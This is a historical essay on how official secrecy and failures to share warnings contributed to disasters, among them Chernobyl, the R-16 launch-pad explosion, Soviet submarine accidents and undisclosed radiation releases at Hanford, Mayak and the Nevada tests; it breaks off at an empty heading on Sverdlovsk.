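In September 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's unit 1. The IAEA's advisers concluded that this accident and the one at Leningrad had exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK, and that the changes made afterwards were very limited at most. It is much less clear who read the findings on the unit 1 accident, and what they ordered, than it is for Leningrad.

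According to Shlyakhter and Wilson's *Chernobyl*, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. He almost certainly knew of the one at his own plant, and he had good reason to deny knowing, since a Soviet court convicted him over the 1986 disaster. It is easier to believe that he did not know of the Leningrad accident, because the Chernobyl plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, says that the staff knew practically nothing about it.

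### The control rods

Operators insert control rods to stop a chain reaction. In the RBMK, inserting them could briefly speed it up.

Each rod moved up and down in its own channel of water, with the absorber in its upper part and a length of graphite hanging beneath. When the absorber was raised, the graphite kept water out of the channel, because water absorbs neutrons. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it.

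When an operator pressed the shutdown button, the rod started down. Its absorber entered the top edge of the core, where it had little effect at first, while the graphite pushed out water at the bottom that had been absorbing neutrons. The core was so large that its lower half could behave almost like a separate reactor, and losing the water there sped up the chain reaction until the absorber had moved far enough to outweigh the effect.

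One such rod made little difference, but the effect added up if the operators had raised nearly all the rods. Later research found that a shutdown strongly slowed the reaction when there were about 30 rods' worth in the core. With 15, it achieved little in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

The 1965 draft design had absorbers 7 metres long, the full height of the core. The designers later cut most of them to 5 metres and reduced the number of emergency rods from 68 to 21.

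Engineers found the effect in late 1983 while testing two new reactors before they went into service, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown might add to the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer told every plant with RBMKs that he intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.

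Nobody put this limit into the operating instructions or redesigned the rods, although engineers had suggested several ways to redesign them. One proposal from 1977 was to push short rods in from below during an emergency shutdown, but most RBMKs, including unit 4, were never modified this way. Many of those who knew about the problem apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

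Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, writes that nobody told the operating community about the effect. The IAEA's advisers and the Chernobyl plant say that the news went to every RBMK plant. Both accounts can be right if managers received the news but didn't pass it on to the operators, which would fit the Shteynberg commission's finding that the operators received no explanation.

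### The night of the accident

The operators of unit 4 were carrying out a safety test. In a power cut, the plant needed its slowing turbine to power the cooling pumps for a short time, and earlier tests had shown that the voltage fell too quickly. On the afternoon of 25 April the grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test until after midnight.

At 00:28 the reactor's power dropped almost to zero, for reasons that remain unclear. Xenon was building up, and the operators pulled out control rods to bring the reactor back, as Karrask had done at Leningrad. They reached 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 and went ahead with the test. By a later calculation, the core then held the equivalent of about eight control rods.

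At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Within three seconds the power had passed its alarm level, and by one estimate it reached at least 140 times the reactor's full power. The explosion lifted the 2,000-tonne cover off the core. Two workers died at once or within hours, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness.

The rods may not have started the runaway. The pumps were slowing down at the same time, which let more water boil. The IAEA's advisers thought that the rods were probably decisive but that a pump failure or a burst tube could have set off much the same accident.

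### Two international reports

In August 1986, Soviet scientists described the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. They blamed it on an improbable series of violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this in their first report that September, then revised it in INSAG-7 six years later:

| What the operators did | First report, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it at the time |
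| Switched off the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and did not affect the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Kept too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than the first report recognised |

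INSAG-7 put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to pass on operating experience. It still condemned the operators' decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned.

The Soviet delegation did not mention the rod effect in Vienna. Foreign analysts worked through the data it released, and some could not reproduce the power surge from steam alone. They publicly suggested the rods as another cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders with the design data had found the fault within about a year, which suggests that publishing the design earlier might have exposed it before anyone died.

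According to Shlyakhter and Wilson, the Soviet delegates in Vienna had orders not to meet foreigners or answer their questions, but their leader, Valerii Legasov, got the policy changed. Legasov reportedly told Soviet colleagues afterwards that he had not lied there but had not told the whole truth.

Soviet investigators had reached a fuller explanation before the Vienna meeting. Chernobyl NPP reports that a government commission found serious design faults in May 1986 and blamed both ministries and the regulator, but the public heard only about the errors of the plant's managers. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities had announced repairs: extra absorbers, a higher minimum number of rods and a new upper stop that kept the rods 1.2 metres inside the core.

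### How much did secrecy explain?

Shlyakhter and Wilson call the Chernobyl accident an inevitable result of secrecy. The Leningrad accident fits that explanation well. The weapons ministry had information that Chernobyl's operators needed, and it refused to share it with them even though they ran the same type of reactor.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the rod effect. Engineers had discovered the effect at two reactors, including Chernobyl's unit 4. The designers, the Kurchatov Institute and the plant managers all knew about it, but it was not repaired before the accident.

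Cost explains some of the reactor's weaknesses. The steam effect was so strong partly because the designers wanted to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Chernobyl NPP puts Soviet spending on safety studies for nuclear plants at less than a tenth of the American figure. But moving the upper stop for the rods can't have been very expensive, given how soon it followed the accident. (Keeping more absorber in the core did require richer fuel, so it was not free.)

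The pressure to produce electricity affected the design as well as the operators. An RBMK station could supply a large share of its region's power, so for most emergencies the designers chose a controlled reduction in power over a sudden shutdown. This helps explain why they resisted a faster shutdown system, but the rod fault made even their own system unreliable.

Overconfidence seems to me the wrong thing to separate from secrecy altogether.

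Soviet engineers had come to believe that good operating instructions were enough to guarantee safety, because military reactors had run for many years without a publicly known accident. Officials had concealed the failures that might have changed their minds, including the 1957 explosion at Mayak. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, leaders of the Soviet nuclear industry announced that "such accident was impossible under socialism".

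Nobody could overrule the designers. The nuclear safety regulator was a division of the weapons ministry until 1984. The Shteynberg commission found that unit 4's design broke nine articles of the Soviet nuclear safety rules, and that the designers listed no violations in the documents they sent for approval. Confidence and weak regulation therefore explain the inaction after 1983 better than secrecy between the two ministries, although secrecy helped both persist.

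### Three Mile Island and the sharing of experience

The American nuclear power industry had no such secrecy, but it also failed to pass on a warning. The warning was a near miss at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open on 24 September 1977. The reactor was losing water, but a misleading gauge reading suggested that it had too much, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the operators noticed the open valve and closed off the line.

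Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. He wanted the company to send its customers new instructions. His warning stalled between departments, and no instructions went out.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators cut back the emergency cooling there too, but this reactor had been running at nearly full power. Nobody closed off the valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

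Openness had not ensured that the warning from Ohio reached Pennsylvania, but it made that failure hard to hide after the accident. A presidential commission traced Dunn's warning and published its findings that October. Soviet engineers could also read the lessons of Three Mile Island, but the head of the IAEA wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its staff study incidents at all member plants and share the lessons. Teams that include experienced operators from other plants inspect each site. In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to do similar work internationally. Its members included Soviet plants.

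Both bodies keep their reviews of individual plants confidential. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a plant has corrected its faults, but it lets an operator admit a mistake to others who run the same kind of reactor without telling the public. Such an arrangement would have let Borets read the log at Leningrad.

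## What did concealment cost the Soviet rocket, space and submarine programs?

For about thirty years the Soviet government hid nearly every fatal accident in its missile, space and submarine programs from the public. It hid less from the people who built and ran the machines, who most needed the warnings, but how much they heard varied by case.

### The launch-pad explosion of 1960

On 24 October 1960 a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan now called Baikonur. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the accident from eyewitness accounts and documents that Russians began publishing in 1989.

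The R-16's fuel and oxidiser ignited on contact. The crew filled the tanks on 23 October and had no procedure for draining them. They soon found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers accepted. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes, the seals that kept propellant out of the pipes leading to the engines. Without those seals, the missile could stand fuelled for two days at most. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it down, and that their superiors had refused.

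The Kremlin was reportedly calling Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, to ask when the missile would fly. Nedelin drove to the pad and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from it. All unnecessary staff should have left before the fuelling, but nobody felt able to enforce that rule against Nedelin, and about 250 people were still near the missile that evening.

Short of time, the crew ran several tests at once, then left a sequencing switch, which turned on the missile's systems in order, at its post-launch setting. By the time somebody noticed, the crew had switched on the batteries and burst the seals in the second stage. As the switch returned to zero, it opened a valve that ignited the second-stage engine, and the flame burned into the full fuel tank below.

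Secrecy may have contributed a little. By one account, the only available diagram of the electrical system was with an engineer who had no permission to enter the pad. But rank and haste explain the deaths much better, because the people in charge knew about the leak, the burst seals and the crowd. Nobody was hurt when an American Titan I missile blew up in California that December. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* notes that the US Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket.

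Secrecy hindered the survivors' treatment. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned them, and the doctors had to ask several times. Of the 49 injured, 16 died in the following months. Nobody knows whether any of them died because of the delay.

The official list, which stayed in a secret archive until the 1990s, records 74 people killed on the pad. The 16 later deaths and two more bodies bring the total to 92. A state commission counted 78 in 1994, and The Space Review gives estimates from 60 to 150.

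Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and mentioned no other victims. Officials advised the victims' families to tell people the same story. By December, about two months later, an Italian news agency was reporting that a rocket explosion had killed 100 people, and the *New York Times* repeated the report. In 1965 CIA analysts concluded, correctly, that the missile had probably been the first R-16. The Soviet public did not learn of the explosion until the magazine *Ogonyok* published an article about it in 1989, 29 years after it happened.

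A commission under Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, arrived the next morning to investigate. It blamed overconfident managers and a control system that let the engine valve open during preparations. Resetting the switch before turning on the batteries would have prevented the fire. The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It punished nobody, and Brezhnev reportedly said that "all guilty had been punished already".

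It also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and testing to resume in November, a schedule that showed little new caution. The next new missile launched from the range, presumably another R-16, failed in flight in February 1961. By 1965, though, the R-16 was the most widely deployed Soviet intercontinental missile, so the engineers had evidently corrected its worst faults.

Some of the survivors' colleagues also remembered the danger of working around a fueled rocket. After a failed launch of an early Soyuz spacecraft, the engineer Arkady Ostashev, whose brother had died in the 1960 explosion, proposed draining the spacecraft's hydrogen peroxide on the pad. RussianSpaceWeb reports that two colleagues argued for leaving it aboard to save time.

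### Plesetsk and the blamed crew

An accident with a leaking rocket also happened in June 1973 at Plesetsk, a military launch site in northern Russia. A faulty sensor led the staff to overfill a fuel tank, so they drained some fuel and refilled it. The launch sequence stopped automatically 15 seconds before lift-off. Men then went out to make the rocket safe, and it exploded, killing nine of them.

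On 18 March 1980 a Vostok-2M rocket carrying a military satellite exploded during fuelling at the Plesetsk cosmodrome. The death toll was 50 in the first official count and 48 in later ones. Most of the dead were conscripts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Space Accident Told*.

The official investigators blamed the ground crew, including men who had died, for breaking fire-safety rules. The rocket had failed in flight only once in 16 years, and this would have been about its 70th launch, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. By the rule of three, 69 fuellings without an explosion put the 95% upper bound on the explosion rate at 3/69, or about one in every 23 fuellings. Even a fault that destroyed one rocket in 50 during fuelling would have had about a one-in-four chance of causing no explosions in 69 fuellings.

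In the summer of 1981, a crew at Plesetsk narrowly avoided a similar explosion. New investigators traced the danger to a component whose material could react explosively with hydrogen peroxide, which the rocket carried along with its main fuel. Peroxide breaks down into oxygen and water and releases heat, and certain metals greatly speed this up. RussianSpaceWeb's *Facilities of Plesetsk Cosmodrome* calls the component a valve and dates the near miss to 23 June. Other accounts say it was a fuel filter with lead solder and give the date as 23 July.

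RussianSpaceWeb cites a Russian source who thought this proved the first investigation wrong, but that goes slightly too far, because nobody could confirm which type of filter the destroyed rocket had carried. In 1999 an investigating committee called the solder only the probable cause.

Even so, the first verdict left other crews in danger. Another Vostok-2M took off from a neighbouring pad less than three months after the explosion, and crews worked for more than a year under an official explanation that blamed their own carelessness. People who knew the case doubted the verdict, but no victim's lawyer or rival manufacturer could demand to examine the filters. The question was reopened only after a near miss, and another closed investigation then identified the component responsible.

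The outside world learned about both Plesetsk accidents in September 1989, when the Soviet Union first let foreign journalists visit. Residents of Mirny, the town where the launch staff lived, had known about the 1980 disaster for years. According to Deseret News, outsiders learned of it when reporters saw a memorial to the dead in the town's main square.

### A cosmonaut's death and the Apollo 1 fire

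Valentin Bondarenko, at 24 the youngest of the first cosmonaut trainees, died on 23 March 1961, less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space. He was near the end of a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber when he cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and tossed it away without looking. It landed on an electric hot plate. The air contained extra oxygen, and the fire spread to his clothes at once. The doctor on duty could not open the hatch, because the pressure inside held it shut, and letting the air out took several minutes. Bondarenko died of his burns within hours.

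Oberg (1988), in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, traces how the story of Valentin Bondarenko's death came out. A cosmonaut's 1977 book included a friendly sketch of "young Valentin" without hinting that he was dead. In 1982 an émigré mentioned a fire in a pressure chamber, and two years later an émigré surgeon published a description of treating the victim. The newspaper *Izvestiya* finally named Bondarenko in April 1986.

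By then the Americans had suffered a similar fire. On 27 January 1967 three astronauts were rehearsing a launch in the Apollo 1 spacecraft, which technicians had filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, probably because of faulty wiring or plumbing, and it took five minutes to remove the hatch. All three died. Oberg points out that both cabins contained materials that burned fiercely in oxygen, and neither had a quick-release hatch or effective fire-fighting equipment. He argues that merely knowing an oxygen fire had killed a cosmonaut might have prevented the American deaths.

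The United States already had many warnings of its own. Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, counts at least seven oxygen-related fires at American test facilities before Apollo 1. Three broke out during uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support equipment, and another killed two Navy divers in 1965. Four days after Apollo 1, a fire in a pure-oxygen chamber killed two Air Force technicians. Front-page coverage of Apollo 1 had not prevented that fire, so a report from Moscow six years earlier might not have done much for Apollo.

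American journals had also described the fire danger of high oxygen levels. *The Apollo 1 Fire* (Campbell, 2017) cites a 1964 Navy study that recommended keeping oxygen below 40%. NASA used pure oxygen because it allowed a lower cabin pressure and so a much lighter spacecraft. After two fires during NASA's tests, its specialists argued that adding nitrogen would not solve the problem, because any air people can breathe would also feed a fire.

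Campbell did find one gap: nobody had published a study of pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure, which was the condition on the launch pad. An account of Bondarenko's accident would not have filled that gap, because his chamber contained about 60% oxygen. The hatch supports Oberg's argument better. The doctor's struggle to open it clearly showed how internal pressure could trap a crew, and NASA redesigned the Apollo hatch only after its own men had died.

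A leak in 1961 might also have been hard to recognise as true. Western newspapers printed so many stories about dead cosmonauts that Oberg spent 1972 and 1973 investigating them, and he concluded that every report of a secret death in flight was baseless. One false story, about a pilot who returned from orbit injured, may have started as a garbled version of Bondarenko's death.

Oberg's stronger example is the first spacewalk, in March 1965. The cosmonaut Alexei Leonov had great trouble moving outside his spacecraft and nearly died, but Soviet officials described the walk as effortless. NASA then underestimated the difficulty, and an American astronaut got into serious trouble on a spacewalk in mid-1966. This time the Americans had no accident reports of their own to consult. Their one previous spacewalk had gone fairly well, which may have misled them about as much as the Soviet story did.

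### Two Soyuz accidents

In April 1967 Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed during landing. The Soviet press blamed twisted parachute lines and gave few other details. In fact the main parachute had stuck in its container.

The program's engineers knew the craft was not ready. Victor Yevsikov, who worked on its heat shield and later emigrated, wrote that all four preliminary launches had failed in some way and that the chief designer had reportedly refused to approve the flight. In this account, which Oberg quotes, Yevsikov blamed the Communist Party for ordering a launch in time for the May Day celebrations.

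Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* cites the chief designer's notes, which show Komarov himself pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible. The head of cosmonaut training wrote in his diary that he was pleased by the trouble with the uncrewed craft, because it proved the value of having a pilot. People inside the program knew about the four bad tests, and several of them wanted to fly anyway. Outsiders might have asked why those tests justified a fifth launch with a man aboard.

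Engineers enlarged the parachute container afterwards, and crewed Soyuz flights resumed in October 1968. In June 1971 the three men of Soyuz 11, who had no pressure suits, died when their cabin lost its air on the way down. Despite its secrecy, the Soviet program corrected this fatal fault by modifying the capsule so that later crews could wear suits.

While preparing for a joint mission with NASA, Soviet engineers also told their American colleagues about the leak. Oberg, writing in 1988, said that the Soviet press had still not published this explanation. Charles adds that NASA made little use of the information, and that shuttle astronauts flew without such suits until after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

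### Three submarines

The nuclear submarine K-8 lost coolant from a reactor in October 1960, and its crew improvised a way to keep water flowing through the core. On 4 July 1961, the missile submarine K-19 had a similar emergency in the North Atlantic. Neither submarine had a permanent backup cooling system. Men on K-19 took turns in the reactor compartment, without proper radiation suits, to weld together a makeshift one, and eight of them died within weeks. The navy swore the survivors to secrecy but reportedly fitted backup cooling to other submarines. The K-8 accident had not led to that change in time for K-19.

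K-27 was an experimental submarine with reactors cooled by molten lead and bismuth instead of water. In May 1968 impurities in the metal blocked the flow through one reactor, and the fuel overheated. The crew did not realise how badly they had damaged the reactor, and nine men died of radiation. The K-19 crew's experience could have taught them to leave the reactor compartment sooner, but not how to recognise a blockage in liquid metal. Soviet specialists learned from studying the accident how to keep the metal clean, and applied this in later submarines with the same kind of reactor.

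The accident at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, is harder to excuse. On 10 August 1985 workers were refueling the submarine K-431. They had not seated the reactor lid properly and were lifting it again when, by the usual account, a passing boat's wake rocked the floating crane. The lid rose too far and pulled the control rods out with it. The resulting chain reaction blew the reactor open and killed ten men.

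Twenty years earlier, in February 1965, workers at Severodvinsk had also started an accidental chain reaction by lifting a reactor lid, on the submarine K-11. The navy knew from this accident that a badly handled lid could start a reactor. It is unclear how much the men at Chazhma Bay knew about it, or whether they knew and took the risk anyway. Either way, the navy had not made the operation safe against a wave in those twenty years.

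### Two torpedo accidents

The peroxide that probably destroyed the rocket at Plesetsk also powered some torpedoes, because it let them travel fast and far. On 16 June 1955 one of these torpedoes exploded aboard the British submarine HMS *Sidon* in Portland harbour. Twelve of the crew died, as did a naval doctor who had gone aboard to help. Britain gave up peroxide torpedoes afterwards.

The Soviet navy adopted peroxide torpedoes, and the Russian navy kept them. On 12 August 2000, leaking peroxide caused an explosion in a practice torpedo aboard the *Kursk* in the Barents Sea. Other torpedoes exploded about two minutes later. The accident killed all 118 men aboard. Russian officials gave the wrong date for it, suggested a collision with a foreign submarine and took several days to accept foreign help. Accepting help sooner probably would not have saved the 23 men who survived the explosions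 in the rear of the submarine, because they probably died within hours.

Concealment cannot explain why the Russian navy still had peroxide torpedoes. One had sunk the *Sidon* in full view in a British harbour 45 years before the *Kursk* was lost. By 1981, at least the rocket crews in the Soviet military also knew that peroxide was dangerous if it touched the wrong metal. Sweden used peroxide torpedoes for decades without a comparable disaster, so keeping them could be reasonable, but it required careful maintenance and training. Investigators found both badly lacking on the *Kursk*. The prosecutor's inquiry publicly accepted the torpedo explanation in 2002, and the navy withdrew the type.

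### Russian secrecy in 2019

A fire aboard the *Losharik*, a secret deep-diving nuclear submarine, killed 14 officers on 1 July 2019. The Russian defence ministry announced the deaths the next day but described the vessel only as a research craft. A Kremlin spokesman said further details were a state secret. The defence minister later said publicly that the fire had begun in the battery compartment and that the reactor was safe. These disclosures came far sooner than any received by the families of those killed in 1960, but they gave outsiders no way to check the cause or the repairs.

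On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five specialists from the state nuclear company Rosatom. The defence ministry first described an accident with a liquid-fuelled engine and denied any release of radiation. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice on its website reporting a brief rise in radiation, then removed it. Two days after the explosion Rosatom acknowledged that its staff had been working on a radioactive power source. American officials linked the accident to a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but Russia did not confirm the link.

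Doctors in Arkhangelsk told reporters that nobody had warned them the injured men were contaminated with radioactive material. They had treated the men without protective equipment, and one doctor later tested positive for radioactive caesium. Officials at Tyuratam had at least told the hospital what it was dealing with after the doctors kept asking.

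## Who was harmed by hazards that governments kept secret?

People who don't know about a hazard can't complain about it, move away from it, ask a doctor about it or sue anyone. The program that exposes them therefore gets no signal that something is wrong, and other people bear most of the harm. Radioactive dust and airborne germs are especially easy to hide because nobody can see or smell them. Cancers caused by radiation appear years later and look like other cancers, so even a sick person has little reason to suspect a plant upwind.

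In 1945, radioactive dust from the first atomic test, in New Mexico, contaminated packing material made in Indiana and fogged film at Eastman Kodak. When the AEC began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951, Kodak's staff measured radioactive snow in Rochester, New York, more than 3,000 kilometres away. Film manufacturers complained and threatened to sue, and the AEC agreed to tell them in advance where it expected fallout to land, an arrangement most Americans first heard about in 1997. Farming families got no such forecasts, although their children drank milk from cows that grazed in the fallout.

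Some exposed people learned of the danger within weeks, and others waited about forty years:

| Hazard | Exposure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine releases | Mostly 1944–1947 | 1986 |
| The Green Run at Hanford | December 1949 | 1986; its purpose in 1993 |
| Mayak's waste in the Techa River | 1949–1956 | About 1990 |
| Kyshtym tank explosion | September 1957 | An exile's article in 1976; the Soviet government in 1989 |
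| Nevada fallout | 1951–1962 | Tests known at the time; national dose estimates in 1997 |
| Castle Bravo test | March 1954 | A Japanese newspaper two weeks later |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | April 1979 | Foreign press within about a year; the Russian president in 1992 |

### Hanford's iodine

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American bombs. Its workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to get the plutonium out, and radioactive iodine-131 escaped up the chimneys. Iodine settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) estimates that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, compared with about 15 curies from the accident at Three Mile Island.

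Hanford's health physicists recognised early that its emissions of radioactive iodine were a hazard. They waited for suitable winds, let the fuel cool for longer so that more of the iodine decayed, and from 1948 installed equipment to clean the exhaust. By 1949 they had cut daily emissions by a factor of 1,000 from the wartime peak. They did this without pressure from the neighbours, who did not know about the emissions.

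Hanford's neighbours had no chance to protect themselves during the worst years. In 1946 the Hanford biologist Karl Herde posed as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture to measure contamination on local farms. He held a radiation detector over the animals' thyroids while two security agents distracted the farmers. An early warning might have recommended the wrong precautions, though, because nobody yet knew that milk was the main way the contamination entered people's bodies.

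After the first Soviet atomic test, the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium plants from a distance. On 3 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive material for this purpose in an operation called the Green Run. Its staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the exhaust cleaners off. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it remains after 16 days but only about one part in 2,400 after 90 days. The short cooling alone therefore left about 600 times as much iodine-131 in the fuel as 90 days of cooling would have.

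About 8,000 curies of iodine escaped, though a later reanalysis estimated nearly 11,000. The weather was unsuitable for the experiment, and the cloud hung over the area for several days. Contamination on plants reached 400 times the level that specialists then considered safe for livestock over long periods. Herbert Parker, who managed Hanford, judged the danger to people negligible but wrote that his health staff would resist repeating the experiment.

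The physicist Mark Goodman, who studied the release for ACHRE, thinks the neighbours were mostly lucky, because it was winter and dairy cows were not grazing. He found no sign that anyone had weighed the benefits against the risks, or that American intelligence gained anything lasting from the experiment.

In February 1986 the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, released 19,000 pages about Hanford's early years in response to requests from activists. Reporters and local people found references to the Green Run in the pages.

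In the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle then tested whether the iodine had caused thyroid disease. They examined 3,440 people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven Washington counties. They estimated each person's dose from the plant's emissions, the weather, where the family had lived and how much milk the child had drunk. The final results, which the team published in 2002 and 2004, showed no increase in thyroid disease with higher doses.

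This makes a large epidemic very unlikely, but it cannot rule out a few cases. The researchers estimated doses half a century later, partly from mothers' memories, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the draft thought the team had overstated its ability to detect an effect. ACHRE had expected the early releases to cause about 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 people, and the Green Run to cause 0.04 cancers among 30,000. No study of this size could distinguish such small increases from chance.

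ACHRE also doubted that any federally funded study would convince people such as Tom Bailie, a farmer who grew up near Hanford. He had shown the panel a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid trouble, cancer or disabled children. If the null result is right, decades of secrecy deprived people like him of reassurance they could believe.

### The Techa River and Kyshtym

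Mayak exposed many people besides its own workers to radiation. From 1949 to 1956 the plant discharged about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste, most of it in 1950 and 1951, into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking, fishing and watering their cattle. Soviet doctors began examining villagers in 1951, and officials later closed off the river and moved about 7,500 people away without publicly telling them what was wrong with the water.

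The Soviet authorities therefore did get a signal, from their own doctors, but they kept it from the people who were drinking the water.

The health evidence from the Techa is stronger than the evidence from Hanford. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, a review of the Russian studies, reports that more riverside residents died of cancer between 1950 and 1982 than unexposed people in the same region. This comparison proves little by itself because villages can differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from leukaemia, which was more common among residents who received higher doses. Researchers attributed about 20 of the 50 recorded leukaemia deaths to radiation.

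The estimate was 0.85 extra leukaemia cases per 10,000 people per year for each gray (100 rad) of dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.5. If the number of deaths is uncertain in the same proportion, the true number could be from about 5 to 35. Most of the extra leukaemias appeared 5 to 20 years after the contamination began. By the time the Soviet Union admitted what had happened, most of those patients had been ill or dead for at least twenty years.

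*Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* (Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues, 2008) covers almost 10,000 women from the riverside villages, followed between 1956 and 2004. Their doses, received over years, averaged 0.04 gray and reached at most 0.47. Breast cancer incidence increased with dose. These doses were also reconstructed, but the long follow-up and wide range of doses make the finding difficult to dismiss.

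On 29 September 1957 an underground waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed and the waste dried out. About 2 million curies of radioactivity drifted north-east over an area where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities eventually evacuated between 10,000 and 12,000 people. They moved about 1,100 from the nearest villages within about two weeks, but left others in place for more than a year. A regional newspaper explained the strange glow in the sky as northern lights. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Mayak's own city was not on any public map. Estimates of the deaths vary so much that none is reliable.

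The biologist Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet exile in London, mentioned the explosion in *New Scientist* in 1976, assuming that Western specialists already knew about it. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then worked out the accident's approximate location and size from Soviet papers that described radioactive lakes, fish and plants without giving the source of the radioactivity.

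The CIA had reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals by about 1959, according to documents it released in 1977 after a request by an American anti-nuclear group. Critics accused the agency of keeping quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry. The documents do not establish this motive, and an intelligence agency has other reasons to withhold fragmentary reports from secret informants. Whatever the CIA's motive, people living near Hanford, which also stored radioactive waste in underground tanks, had an interest in knowing that such a tank could explode. In 1990, a year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify Hanford tanks that might release their waste.

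### Nevada and Bikini

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded about 100 bombs at or above ground level in Nevada. It could not hide the tests, which people watched from Las Vegas, but it played down the danger, telling residents in pamphlets that they had no reason to worry. After one test in May 1953, officials told the people of St George, Utah, to stay indoors for a few hours but did not tell families to avoid local milk.

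Thousands of sheep died in the region that spring. Ranchers sued the government and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge ruled that officials had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but a higher court overturned that ruling. The ranchers knew about the tests and could see that their animals had died, but the government held most of the evidence about the cause.

In 1983 Congress ordered an estimate of the iodine doses from the fallout of the Nevada bomb tests. The National Cancer Institute took 14 years to publish it, a delay that secrecy rules do not explain. Its researchers combined the yield of each bomb with records of wind, rain and fallout, then modelled how iodine passed from pasture to milk to people. They estimated that 90 tests had released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, more than 200 times Hanford's total. The average thyroid dose across the country was about 2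 rad, and children who drank a lot of milk received several times more.

In a companion assessment of the results, the Institute of Medicine reported that this fallout might cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers over people's lifetimes, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The estimate was calculated by multiplying estimated doses by risks observed in other irradiated children, not by counting cases, so an error in either the doses or the risks would carry through to the total. The institute advised against screening everyone, because tests would find many harmless lumps and lead to unnecessary surgery.

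On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate it. Its people suffered burns and hair loss, and most of those who were under ten at the time later developed thyroid lumps or other thyroid disease.

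The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. They sailed home, and a Japanese newspaper reported their illness on 16 March. The American government would not tell their doctors what the fallout contained, because its composition could reveal how the bomb worked. Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves and learned a good deal about the bomb. One crewman died that September.

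The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, and the next month the AEC published an account of how far dangerous fallout could spread. The people of Rongelap had received much larger doses than almost anyone in Nevada or Utah. Unlike the islanders, the Japanese fishermen could go home to doctors and reporters whom the American government did not control.

### The Sverdlovsk plume

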